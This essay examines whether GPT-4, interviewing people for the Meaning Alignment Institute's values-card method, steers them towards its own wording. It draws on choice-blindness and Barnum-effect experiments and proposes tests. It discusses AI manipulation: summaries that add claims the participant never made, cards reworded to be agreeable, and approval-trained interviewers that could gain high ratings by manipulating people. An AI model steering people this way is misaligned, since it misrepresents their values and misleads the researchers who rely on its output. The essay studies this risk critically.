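A high endorsement rate in another country would be difficult to compare with the American one, because people in some countries agree with survey statements more readily than people in others. A rate of 95% in one country and 80% in another could reflect different habits of politeness rather than a difference in the quality of the cards. Showing some participants in each country a card written for somebody else would give a local baseline. If 90% of people in the first country also endorsed a stranger's card, but only 30% did in the second, the cards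 would be performing much better in the second country, despite its lower endorsement rate.

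## How the interviewer may steer people towards its own wording

Someone might accept a card that misstates her values out of politeness, but she might also accept it sincerely, because the interview has led her to describe her view in the chatbot's terms. This can happen quickly. In *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, Edelman said that participants spent about eight minutes on the interview.

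The best evidence of how the chatbot was meant to behave would be its prompts, the written instructions for interviewing people and drafting cards. Klingefjord and colleagues leave these out of the paper "for brevity" and direct readers to their public repository. But they describe the instructions, as did the Institute in its two posts from 2023.

According to the paper, the chatbot should keep asking questions until it can "confidently articulate a value in this format". The interview therefore ends when GPT-4 has enough to write a card, which may be before the participant has said everything that matters to her. She might care that the girl considering an abortion has someone to talk to, and also that the law protects the foetus. The first concern fits easily on a card, and once the chatbot has enough to write one, the second may never come up.

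### From an answer to a card

A participant might answer the abortion question with "her body, her choice". The designers have published several ideas of what value such a slogan might express. The Meaning Alignment Institute suggested in its results post that the value might be about acknowledging that people have to live with their decisions. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Edelman explained the nearly identical "My Body, My Choice" as the idea that people have their own information about their lives and grow by wrestling with their own decisions. Klingefjord and colleagues list "pro-choice" beside a participant's criterion about encouraging the girl to choose without imposing any other agenda.

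Living with consequences, growing through hard decisions and being free from pressure are different values. A chatbot guided by the first might ask the girl how she would feel in five years, while one guided by the last might ask whether anyone is pressuring her. Someone who has used the slogan for years may never have considered which of these values they mean, and could probably identify with all three. The follow-up questions should settle which one they mean, but only if the card is based on their answers and not on GPT-4's guesses.

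Many of those questions ask for a personal story. Edelman said on the podcast that he likes to find values in people's behaviour as a way of "reality checking them", and because people can speak with authority about which of their own choices felt meaningful. That is a good reason to ask for stories, but a rule is usually about what everyone should do, not what one person did. For arguments on divisive topics, Edelman recommends that people first discuss how they would like to live themselves, leaving aside what they want from others. Someone whose deepest conviction is that doctors should never end a life would have to start with something else.

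The chatbot also has to move people on from answers that don't count as values. In its design post, the Meaning Alignment Institute gives the example of "making the suckers pay", which the interview should turn into a motive such as "taking agency over my situation". The new wording leaves out the original aim of doing something to other people. Someone who gave the first answer might happily accept the second, because nearly everyone wants some control over their situation.

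Some rules can't be translated into values. The Meaning Alignment Institute admits, "There is not always an underlying value beneath a rule", and says the chatbot then "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". The card is then about a different subject, which the chatbot helped to choose, but a satisfied participant would still be counted as well represented in the survey. The Institute doesn't report how often this happened.

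The chatbot summarises the participant's answers between questions, and its summaries can add things the participant did not say. In the "Religious Adherence" chat, it told the participant that she had been "torn between your personal situation and your faith", although she had said only that she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. It gave six summaries before it showed her the card, and followed each with a new question without asking whether the summary was right. A participant who lets a small mistake pass to answer the next question may end up defending it later.

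When the card appears, the participant has to recognise a statement of her value, which is much easier than producing one. She can agree with one word, but to object she has to notice what is missing and express it in a format she first saw a few minutes ago.

The designers also wanted people with different ideologies to embrace the same card, so its wording had to do more than describe the participant accurately. Edelman said on Clearer Thinking that the chatbot is good at rewriting politically contentious statements "in a way that's more relatable". Klingefjord and colleagues add that having a model generate the cards lets them tune how specific the cards are, so that the values apply in new situations.

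A card may be accurate, relatable and general if the participant's concerns are broad and uncontroversial, but these aims conflict when her concern is narrow or divisive. Greenberg observed on the podcast that Edelman's rewording of "My Body, My Choice" no longer says whether abortion is acceptable. Edelman agreed and called this important. Leaving out the conclusion is sensible for guidance that ChatGPT will use with everyone, but the participant may care most about that conclusion.

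### "Leading the witness"

In August 2023, before the trial, the designers at the Meaning Alignment Institute warned that the "LLM buddy" helping each participant could "lead the witness" by offering cards that inspire people but don't represent their true position. They warned that it might also plant false values that serve the people running the system. They attributed these risks to two features meant to make discussion less ideological: a limited vocabulary, and a language model that helps people articulate and structure their thoughts.

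The same post raised two related concerns. First, the interview might work better for some backgrounds and cultures than for others. If Europeans and Americans got better cards than Nigerians because they had better English or more education, or if other groups became frustrated and gave up, the data would not be representative. Second, describing a value takes more introspection than stating a preference, which might favour people who are good at it.

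Steering could be strongest among the people who object least. Someone who writes little, or finds it hard to describe her motives, gives GPT-4 less information, so the model has to supply more of the card's content. She is also less likely to spot a subtle error and explain it. The Institute could look for this in the American data by checking whether participants who wrote less were more likely to get cards containing ideas they had never mentioned.

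The Meaning Alignment Institute promised to collect data on these problems in its upcoming trial runs. In October, it reported that the process seemed to work across demographics. It had looked at political affiliation, gender and age, and hoped to test income and a wider range of cultures later. It did not report results by education or writing ability, or how often the chatbot had steered people towards its own wording.

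Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) list model bias as a limitation of the transition stories but not of the interview, even though GPT-4 conducts the interview and writes the card. If a story about a fictional person can sway participants, a card that describes them in flattering terms might too.

The paper discusses manipulation, but mainly by outsiders. Klingefjord and colleagues call an alignment target robust if a "resourceful third party" would find it hard to influence. They argue that values cards are harder to fabricate than slogans, which people can pick up from a rousing speech, because a person learns what to attend to only by regularly living by a value.

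This argument is good when participants describe what they attend to in their own words, but it is much weaker when GPT-4 suggests the policies. A person who has never organised her life around curiosity can still read "signs of genuine curiosity in the user" on a card and think it sounds right.

In its October report, the Meaning Alignment Institute considered manipulation by AI companies, which are closer to the interviewer. It said an outside group could audit how the chats had led to the cards. That would be the right check, because it would compare what people said with what GPT-4 wrote. But neither the report nor the paper gives the results of such an audit.

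On its undated technology page, Meaning Labs claims that the chatbot double-checks that it is "not incepting values in people's minds, or finding a value that just sounds good". This seems to be a reply to the Institute's 2023 warning, which also used the word "incepting". The page gives no error rate or example of the check. It also seems to describe the chatbot checking itself, so if GPT-4 misread an answer, it could easily misread it again in the check. A person or a second model reading only the participant's messages would be a more independent judge.

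The researchers prompted GPT-4 and did not train it to maximise the number of participants who said yes, but it could still have steered people in these ways. Later versions might be trained for approval. A comment on *New paper on aligning AI with human values* warns that heavily optimising text for high human ratings gives a model an incentive to manipulate people. The comment was about models trained to follow the values, but the same would apply to an interviewer trained on participants' approvals. Such an interviewer might reach an endorsement rate of 99% by writing cards that are easier to agree with, without describing anyone's values more accurately.

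### The case for an active interviewer

A more passive interviewer would not necessarily get closer to what people care about. Many people would answer with slogans, and political campaigns wrote many of those to influence people, so a participant's first answer may already result from steering. Klingefjord and colleagues are particularly concerned about well-meaning people who defer to a slogan on an issue they haven't thought much about. Asking such people about their own lives at least lets them talk about something they know better than any campaign does.

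The wording of ordinary surveys also influences people's answers. A pollster who asks whether someone is "pro-life" or "pro-choice" has chosen the terms, and the respondent can't ask for a third option. An MGE participant can object to a summary or ask for a different card, though the chatbot doesn't always respond well.

Reframing is also part of the method when people conduct the interview. In an exercise called *Values Elicitation Technique (VETing)*, a team tries to find one of a person's values and then verify it carefully. *Invent It Yourself* describes a three-person version in which two interviewers take turns asking questions and checking the value. According to *Vetting 2.0*, they begin with a meaningful moment from the person's life that lasted between five minutes and an hour. They sort the answers into columns for context, attention and meaning, and eventually produce a sentence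 of the form "When … I will … To …". People don't talk like that unprompted, so the interviewers have to reword what they say.

But these exercises include safeguards that are weaker or missing in the chatbot's interview. The interviewers collect the person's own words and phrases. The *VET Worksheet* instructs them to repeat back what they have written at each step and to ask "what fits and what to discard". Its questions also cover the limits of a value, such as a time when attending to it wasn't the most important thing. *VETing Take 2* tells interviewers to find a second story in which the person lived by the same value, and to check that it is a real value "for this person specifically". An MGE participant, by contrast, sees the finished wording only after a separate prompt has produced it.

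These safeguards take time. Even if each interview lasted only eight minutes, 500 interviews with two interviewers each would take about 130 hours of interviewers' time, and careful checking would take much longer. A chatbot could easily use some of the same safeguards. It could quote the participant's phrases on the card, ask what to discard after every summary, and request a second story before asking for approval.

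Human interviewers can also push people towards a definition they don't share. On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg said some people he knows would regard their own instant, painless death as the worst thing that could happen, while others would mind only the effect on other people. Edelman replied that this didn't seem like a difference in values as he uses the word. He suggested some people find security very meaningful and others find daring meaningful. Greenberg still thought that living a long time could be an intrinsic value, meaning one a person holds for its own sake.

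Greenberg could hold his position because he had his own definition of a value and plenty of time to explain it. A paid participant with neither might have accepted a card about security that was relatable and partly true but left out her wish to go on living.

Still, people can learn something true about themselves from another person's wording. A friend might tell a parent, "I think you're frightened for your son, not angry with him," and she might know immediately that this is right. She didn't think of it herself, but she can check it against what she knows about her feelings. In the trial, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and some of them may well have had this experience while reading their card.

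### When putting a value into words changes it

Charles Taylor, the philosopher who inspired the Institute's definition, argued in his 1977 essay "What Is Human Agency?" that our sense of what matters is often confused or half-formed at first, and that putting it into words partly shapes it. For example, a man who starts to see his restlessness at home as a longing for adventure, rather than as a failure of loyalty, may feel it differently and go on to act differently. This complicates the idea of steering used so far, which assumes that a participant arrives with a value and that the interviewer either captures it or misses it.

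Taylor still thought some descriptions were better than others. People can deceive themselves about what they want, and accepting a false description of their feelings can distort those feelings.

Klingefjord and colleagues draw on Taylor's account of moral learning for their transition stories, but they tend to describe the interview as a way to "uncover" values, and they hope to take "a snapshot of what humans care about". Both phrases imply that the values already existed before the interview. If Taylor is right, some participants' values took their present form during the chat, so there was no finished earlier value to check the card against.

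A good conversation could also leave a participant with a value she wouldn't have written down an hour earlier, so that change alone doesn't show that the chatbot steered her. For example, one parent begins by saying that children need discipline. The chatbot asks when discipline has helped her son, and she remembers how proud he was after finally learning to swim. She realises that she wants him to have that feeling again. Another parent gives the same first answer, but the chatbot tells her that she seems to value her son's sense of achievement. She agrees because it sounds like something a good parent would value, though she has no particular memory in mind.

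Both parents could end up with the same card and give it a 5 in the survey. The first parent reached the value through a memory, and she would probably have objected to a card about obedience. The second might have accepted the obedience card just as readily if the chatbot had suggested it. On Taylor's view, the important difference is whether the participant's own experience could have made her reject the wording.

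Researchers could test for steering by randomly assigning each participant to one of two interviewers. One would look for relatable wording, as in the trial, and the other would keep as closely as possible to the participant's own words and position. A single pair of different cards would be weak evidence of steering, because two good interviews might help the same person articulate different things she cares about. Stronger evidence would be a consistent difference between the groups, for example if religious participants' cards mentioned God half as often with the first interviewer. If both groups still endorsed their cards about 89% of the time, that would show that the endorsement rate can't detect this difference.

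A simpler test would be to tell participants how the interviewer works. After approving a card, they would read that the chatbot was instructed to look beneath slogans and that its wording is meant to appeal even to people who disagree with them. They could then decide whether to keep the card. Those who had recognised their own motive in it should usually keep it, since they would have no reason to disown it. The Institute has already published both facts, so the test would reveal nothing confidential.

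### The test with ideological participants

Klingefjord and colleagues' main evidence against steering is that endorsement did not vary with how ideological a language model rated participants' opening messages. The model rated each message as not, slightly or very ideological, counting slogans, strong judgments about other people's lives and attempts to persuade the reader as signs of ideology.

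The rating captures how people wrote more than how firmly they hold a political view. A woman who has thought about abortion for decades and believes it is killing could score highly because she makes a strong judgment about what others should do. A party activist who writes calmly about "considering all the options" could score low. The question may matter too, since advice to a pregnant girl invites more moral judgment than a request to describe weapons. The researchers don't report whether human readers agreed with the ratings.

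The paper's text also doesn't give the number of people in each group. If only 50 of the roughly 485 participants with a card were very ideological, the 95% interval for the gap between their endorsement rate and everyone else's would extend about nine percentage points either way. The study could easily have missed a moderately lower rate among ideological participants.

A larger sample would reduce the uncertainty, but the result would still be hard to interpret. Suppose 90% of non-ideological participants get an accurate card, but only 50% of very ideological participants do. The two groups' endorsement rates would depend heavily on how often people accept inaccurate cards. Both rows below assume participants accept 90% of accurate cards.

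| Share of inaccurate cards that people accept | Endorsement among non-ideological participants | Endorsement among very ideological participants |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 55% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 87.5% |

In the first row, the ideological participants' dissatisfaction would be obvious. In the second, the difference in accuracy is just as large, but the endorsement rates differ by only two points and are both close to the 89.1% in the trial. The flat result is therefore good evidence against the possibility that GPT-4 often misrepresented ideological participants and they readily rejected inaccurate cards. But it could arise either because the cards were accurate or because participants generally tended to say yes.

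It also can't detect successful steering. People who notice an attempt to convert them may well give low ratings, but those the interviewer has gently led to a more agreeable value have no reason to complain. Their ratings would be as flat as if every card were faithful.

A more direct test would trace each card back to the chat. Readers who didn't know the survey answers could mark whether each attentional policy was raised by the participant, suggested by the chatbot and accepted by the participant, or first appeared on the card. With about four policies on each of 485 cards, they would have roughly 1,900 policies to mark. For participants who saw a canonical card, the readers would also need the custom draft, because the shared wording came from someone else's interview. If GPT-4 supplied far more of the policies for very ideological participants than for others, the equal endorsement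 rates would be a reason to worry about steering. The people whose views the chatbot had changed most would be approving their cards just as often as everyone else.

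## Experiments on accepting text written on one's behalf

Showing people a card that misstates their value is the simplest way to test whether they would notice. The Meaning Alignment Institute's trial did not do this, so nobody knows its false acceptance rate, the share of people who would accept such a card. But psychologists have run comparable experiments since the 1940s, first with personality sketches, later with survey answers and recently with text from language models.

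### A sketch that suited everyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes an experiment on the 39 students in Forer's introductory psychology class. They filled in a questionnaire he had designed about the hobbies, reading, work and secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch had the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

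The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and 34 of them (87%) gave it a 4 or 5. That is close to the 89.1% in the MGE survey, which also counted a 4 or 5 as agreement.

The situations were quite different, though. Forer's students had not talked to anyone about themselves, and their teacher gave them the sketch as the result of a test. They could mark a statement as false but could not ask for a better one. An MGE participant had just spent several minutes explaining her views and could ask for changes, so she should have found it easier to spot text that had nothing to do with her.

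Most of Forer's statements were also true of most people, but his students mistakenly thought the sketch described them in particular. A values card could fail in the same way. Nearly every participant would agree that ChatGPT should help a girl considering an abortion to think carefully. A card with that value would be accurate, and people would sincerely accept it, but their acceptance would not show that the interview had discovered anything about them. This may not matter to a company looking for values everyone can share, but it is a problem for the claim that GPT-4 uncovered what each person cares about.

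After rating the sketch, the students marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. Sixteen had called the sketch perfect, but only two marked all 13 statements as true, so at least 14 had called it perfect while doubting part of it. They were more discerning about single statements. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more likely to mislead than ratings of specific statements. The MGE chatbot could easily have asked about each policy on a card.

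Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the research in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* and agreed that people accept such sketches as accurate descriptions of themselves.

### Defending answers they never gave

In choice blindness research, people accept something that contradicts what they have just said. In the first experiment, participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. In three of 15 rounds, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

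*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions have been altered. In a park in Sweden, 160 people rated 12 statements about moral principles or current issues from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree), then read three of them aloud and explained their ratings. A hidden slip of paper had reversed the meaning of two of the three statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

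Participants accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one of their two. They often argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. People with strong opinions on a statement were more likely to notice that it had been reversed, but even those who had chosen a 1 or a 9 missed 31.4% of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than others.

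Hall and colleagues had tried to make it easy to object. They told participants there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. Anyone who noticed a problem could say they must have misread the statement. The experimenter also summed up each answer in a question beginning "so you do agree that", much as the MGE chatbot summarised what participants told it.

However, these participants thought they were looking at their own earlier answers, which people have little reason to check. A values card was presented as a draft, and the chatbot asked what was wrong with it. The people in the park had also given only a number, without an explanation, before the swap. A participant who had just told a chatbot about a frightening time in college would probably reject a card that contradicted her. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card objected repeatedly to a much smaller error.

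But GPT-4 would rarely write the exact opposite of what someone had said. It was more likely to leave out a concern or add a policy the participant had never mentioned, and both are harder to spot than a reversal. The false acceptance rate for cards could therefore be higher or lower than in the park.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, swapped people's answers to political statements in Argentina, in person and online. Participants were less confident in the swapped answers than in their real ones, even when they had not detected the swap. Someone who accepts an inaccurate card might likewise be slightly less confident in it, and asking about confidence could reveal this.

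The experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is closer to the Institute's trial in its participants and material. Fifty people from Prolific chose the better of two AI-written replies and then explained their choice. In a fifth of the rounds, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%). One participant chose a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with Venus. On the next page, the participant praised the rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it claimed that Lucifer is a planet.

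The texts were unfamiliar and unrelated to the participants' own lives, so 91% is probably too high for values cards. But personal relevance may lower that figure less than one would expect. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that it made no difference among young people.

Wu also found that people can notice a swap without objecting. Nine participants reported no swaps at the time but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Paid participants may let an error pass because they want to finish, or because they assume the mistake was their own. If so, an MGE participant's failure to object to a card would be weaker evidence of endorsement than it seems.

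### When a model supplies the ideas

People may also accept a model's text because it has influenced what they think. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues gave people an AI writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media. The assistant shifted both the opinions they expressed in writing and the attitudes they reported afterwards.

In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants wrote with an opinionated assistant and accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The study did not strictly establish causation, and its strongest conclusions apply only to assistants that offer opinionated suggestions.

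A values card could go wrong in the same way. A parent might honestly agree with every line of a card that leaves out her main worry because the chatbot never asked about it. But MGE participants had an important advantage over these writers, because they described their views before GPT-4 drafted anything.

Just reading a model's text can also influence people's attitudes. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search pages. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its position than those who saw none. The summaries covered public issues and, unlike values cards, did not claim to state the reader's own view. Participants were not interviewed first and had no draft to correct.

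Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied twenty people in their twenties who chatted with a companion chatbot for an average of 3.3 hours over several weeks. A language model then answered five questions on behalf of each person, including three that the person had written. It produced one answer based on the chats, one based on the person's scores in a values questionnaire, one based on random values and one meant to express the opposite of the person's views. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them, without knowing where it came from.

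| Basis of the answer | Responsibility of the wealthy | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

This is encouraging for MGE because, after a long conversation, people clearly preferred answers written for them to answers written for nobody in particular, and they usually found the opposites easy to identify. But answers based on random values scored around the middle of the scale, partly because some were pleasant and general enough to suit anyone. One man gave the top rating to both the answer based on his chats and its supposed opposite, explaining that they did not contradict each other. The ratings also don't separate an answer's content from its style, so a familiar tone could have raised the score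 of an answer that got someone's values wrong.

Later, the same man saw that the model had given him 2 out of 6 for caring about his country's security, which he had rated 5. The subject had never come up in his chats, and the model's explanation was that he didn't really think about it. He read this and said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Another participant disagreed when the model gave him a 2 for caring about nature, which he had rated 6. He thought his comments about meditation should have made the connection obvious. The study had only 20 participants, recruited through personal and professional networks, so it can't establish how common either reaction is.

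### Cards that suited every question

MGE participants saw other people's cards, and they chose cards from the other two questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues treat this as evidence for the cards, but Forer's personality sketch would pass the same test because it is general enough to suit people in every group.

The cards can't have been quite as generic as that sketch, since participants chose only about 38% of those they saw, while Forer's students accepted an average of 10.2 of his 13 statements, or 78%. But the tasks were different. Forer's students judged each statement separately, whereas someone picking wise cards from a set of six may choose a few favourites and leave others she also agrees with.

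The software may also have helped make the two rates equal. It favoured cards that people selected often relative to how often they appeared, and a card does well on this measure if people choose it whatever question they are answering. A few generic cards could therefore have appeared on many screens even if most of the 85 were quite specific.

The trial's data would allow two better checks. In one, readers who don't know where the cards came from would try to match each card to its question. If they did little better than the one in three expected from guessing, the cards would be generic. They could probably match "Inspiring Discipline", but other cards might be harder.

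The other check is whether different groups of people choose different cards. "Informed Autonomy", for example, might apply to both abortion and parenting and still express a particular view of how to treat someone. If so, some groups should choose it much more often than others. If every group chose it equally often, researchers would learn little about participants from that choice.

### Working back from the acceptance rate

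Suppose that a share *a* of the cards are faithful, meaning that they state the participant's value. People accept faithful cards at a rate *s* and unfaithful ones at a rate *f*, the false acceptance rate. The observed acceptance rate *r* is then

$$r = a s + (1-a)f$$

which can be rearranged to give the share of faithful cards:

$$a = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

The survey gives only *r*, and even setting *r* to 89.1% treats a question about several values as if it were about one card. *s* and *f* are assumptions, and the table shows the share of faithful cards for different combinations of them.

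| Assumed *f* | *a* if *s* = 90% | *a* if *s* = 95% | *a* if *s* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.5% | 91% | 84% |
| 60% | 97% | 83% | 73% |
| 85% | 82% | 41% | 27% |

If people accept 95% of faithful cards, the same survey result could mean that nine in ten cards were faithful or only four in ten, depending on *f*. The estimate also depends on the value assumed for *s*, especially when *f* is high, because the formula then divides by a very small number.

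Borrowing *f* from other experiments doesn't help much. With *s* at 95%, the park experiment's 53% acceptance rate would imply that 86% of the cards were faithful, and Forer's 87% would imply about a quarter. Wu's 91% would give a negative share, which is impossible, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong for MGE. These experiments show that people can accept wrong or generic text very often, but they don't measure how often people would accept a wrong values card.

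A high false acceptance rate would also magnify sampling error. The margin of 2.7 percentage points around the 89.1% would grow to about four points around *a* if *f* were 30%, and to 27 points if *f* were 85%.

How much we can learn about a card from one person's yes also depends on *f*. If *f* is 30% and *s* is 95%, 91% of all cards are faithful, as are 97% of accepted cards. If *f* is 85% instead, 41% of all cards and 44% of accepted cards are faithful, so we would learn almost nothing about a person's card from her yes.

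The formula treats every card as either faithful or unfaithful, but many cards might capture only part of a value. Researchers would need to set a standard, for instance that the participant would not want to replace any of the card's policies. They couldn't simply ask outsiders to apply it. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 1,079 people rated the values expressed in social media posts and agreed little with each other. An off-the-shelf language model agreed with them even less. Judging a stranger's post is different from judging one's own card, but the result suggests that a test should rely on the participant's own judgments where possible.

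### Showing people someone else's card

The most direct way to measure *f* is to use foils, which are cards from other people's interviews. After the usual interview, randomly chosen participants would see a foil instead of their own card, and the chatbot would ask the usual question about it. If 150 people saw foils and 60% accepted them, the 95% interval for *f* would run from 52% to 68%. With *s* still assumed to be 95%, this would imply that between 78% and 86% of the cards in the trial were faithful, a much narrower range than 41% to 91%. The experiment would need fewer than a third as many people as the original trial.

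The foil would have to come from an interview about the same question, because someone interviewed about parenting would immediately spot a card about the Capitol riot. The foil could also happen to state the participant's own value, which would make *f* look too high. This could occur often, since about 485 people in the trial shared only 85 cards. Researchers could reduce the problem by using several foils, some more similar to the participant's real card than others, and checking whether less similar foils are accepted less often. They would also have to tell participants about the deception afterwards and give them their real cards.

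A choice between the two cards would avoid the deception. Participants would see their own card beside a foil and say which one came from their interview. If a share *k* recognise their own card and everyone else guesses, the share of correct answers is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

so 75% correct answers would mean that half of the participants recognised their card. Psychologists have run a similar test with personality profiles and horoscopes. People picked out their real profile more often than chance would allow, but they could not pick out their real horoscope.

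Participants might recognise their card from a detail they had mentioned, such as swimming lessons, without judging whether it states their value, so both cards would need to leave such details out. Forer's results also suggest a simpler test. Researchers could add one policy from somebody else's card to each participant's card and ask participants to cross out any line that isn't theirs. Someone who leaves the extra line in has either accepted a mistake or found that it applies to her too, and a follow-up question could help to tell which.

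### Two drafts of the same interview

A stranger's card may be too easy to reject. GPT-4's mistakes would be subtler, so researchers could also have it write two drafts from the same chat, one following the trial's instructions and one staying closer to the participant's words. One group would accept or reject a single draft, while another would compare both and could answer that neither was right. If people accepted each kind of draft about 90% of the time on its own but 80% preferred the same kind in the comparison, the acceptance rates would not have shown a real difference in quality.

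In a blind choice in *AI and My Values*, 15 of the 20 participants preferred a chart of their values based on their own questionnaire answers to one a model had inferred from their chats. Yet 18 of the same 20 agreed that a model-made map of the topics in their chats was accurate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the map and the chart showed different things. But they do show that people can approve of a model's picture of them and still prefer one based on their own answers in a harder test like a blind choice.

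A comparison shows only which draft is better, and both could be poor. Researchers could learn more by adding a swap like Wu's. After a participant chose a draft, the next page would show her the other one and ask her to explain why it fits. This would measure choice blindness for text about a person's own values right after an interview, which is the situation that matters for MGE.

### Coming back some weeks later

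The Institute could also interview the same people again after three or four weeks. The second interview would need to start without access to the first card. If a participant's new chat led to a similar card, her value would at least not have depended on one day's mood or one run of questions. Afterwards, she could try to pick out her first card from a set of six.

Researchers should not ask participants to remember how they rated the card. Three weeks after revealing his trick, Forer asked 32 of his students to recall their ratings of the sketch. Of the 16 who had given it a 5, eight remembered giving a lower rating. He thought they were protecting their self-esteem.

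A participant might express the same value in a second interview because GPT-4 suggested it to her in the first. Wu cites experiments in which swapped choices affected what people chose later, and in which reversed political answers changed their voting intentions. Rieznik and colleagues found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, so this effect may depend on the setting. To test whether it occurs with values cards, some participants would need to go through the first interview without seeing the card GPT-4 drafted. If their second interviews produced cards similar to those unseen drafts, the drafts' influence on the participants could not explain the similarity.

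### Predicting later choices

A faithful card should also help predict its owner's choices, which would be evidence that doesn't depend on her endorsing it. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti, 2025), participants made moral decisions in a realistic role-playing game, and ChatGPT wrote a narrative moral profile of each person. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with participants' answers to a questionnaire on new moral dilemmas. They report better predictions when the instructions led the model to connect people's actions with their motives and their knowledge of the subject.

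An MGE experiment could ask participants to choose between pairs of ChatGPT replies to questions that did not come up in the interview. A predictor would guess each choice twice, once using the participant's own card and once using a stranger's. If the guesses were right 70% of the time with the participant's own card and 69% with a stranger's, the cards would contain very little information about individuals. If accuracy with a stranger's card were 58% instead, they would contain a good deal.

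People could make these predictions too. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines a distortion by its effect on how readers perceive a writer, rather than by changes in the text. A similar test of MGE would show some readers a participant's own messages and others her card, then have both groups guess which replies she preferred. If the card led readers to expect quite different choices from the ones she made, it would have misrepresented her even if she had approved it. The study also examines whether developers can reduce distortions without making people like the writing help less, so it treats accuracy and popularity separately.

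A language model would be cheaper, but it might need some of the participant's earlier choices to learn how they read the replies. Epstein and colleagues trained a model and adapted it to each person using a few of that person's ratings. People then agreed with the model's predictions about the values in posts more than they agreed with other people. In an MGE test, the model would have to use the same earlier choices whether it was predicting from the participant's own card or a stranger's, because it might do well without using the card at all.

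The most useful pairs of replies would be similar in style and split participants about evenly. People may prefer a reply because it is shorter or friendlier, and a faithful card would not predict that. If nearly everyone prefers the same reply, even a generic card will seem to work. With an even split, a guess based on what most people want would be right only about half the time.
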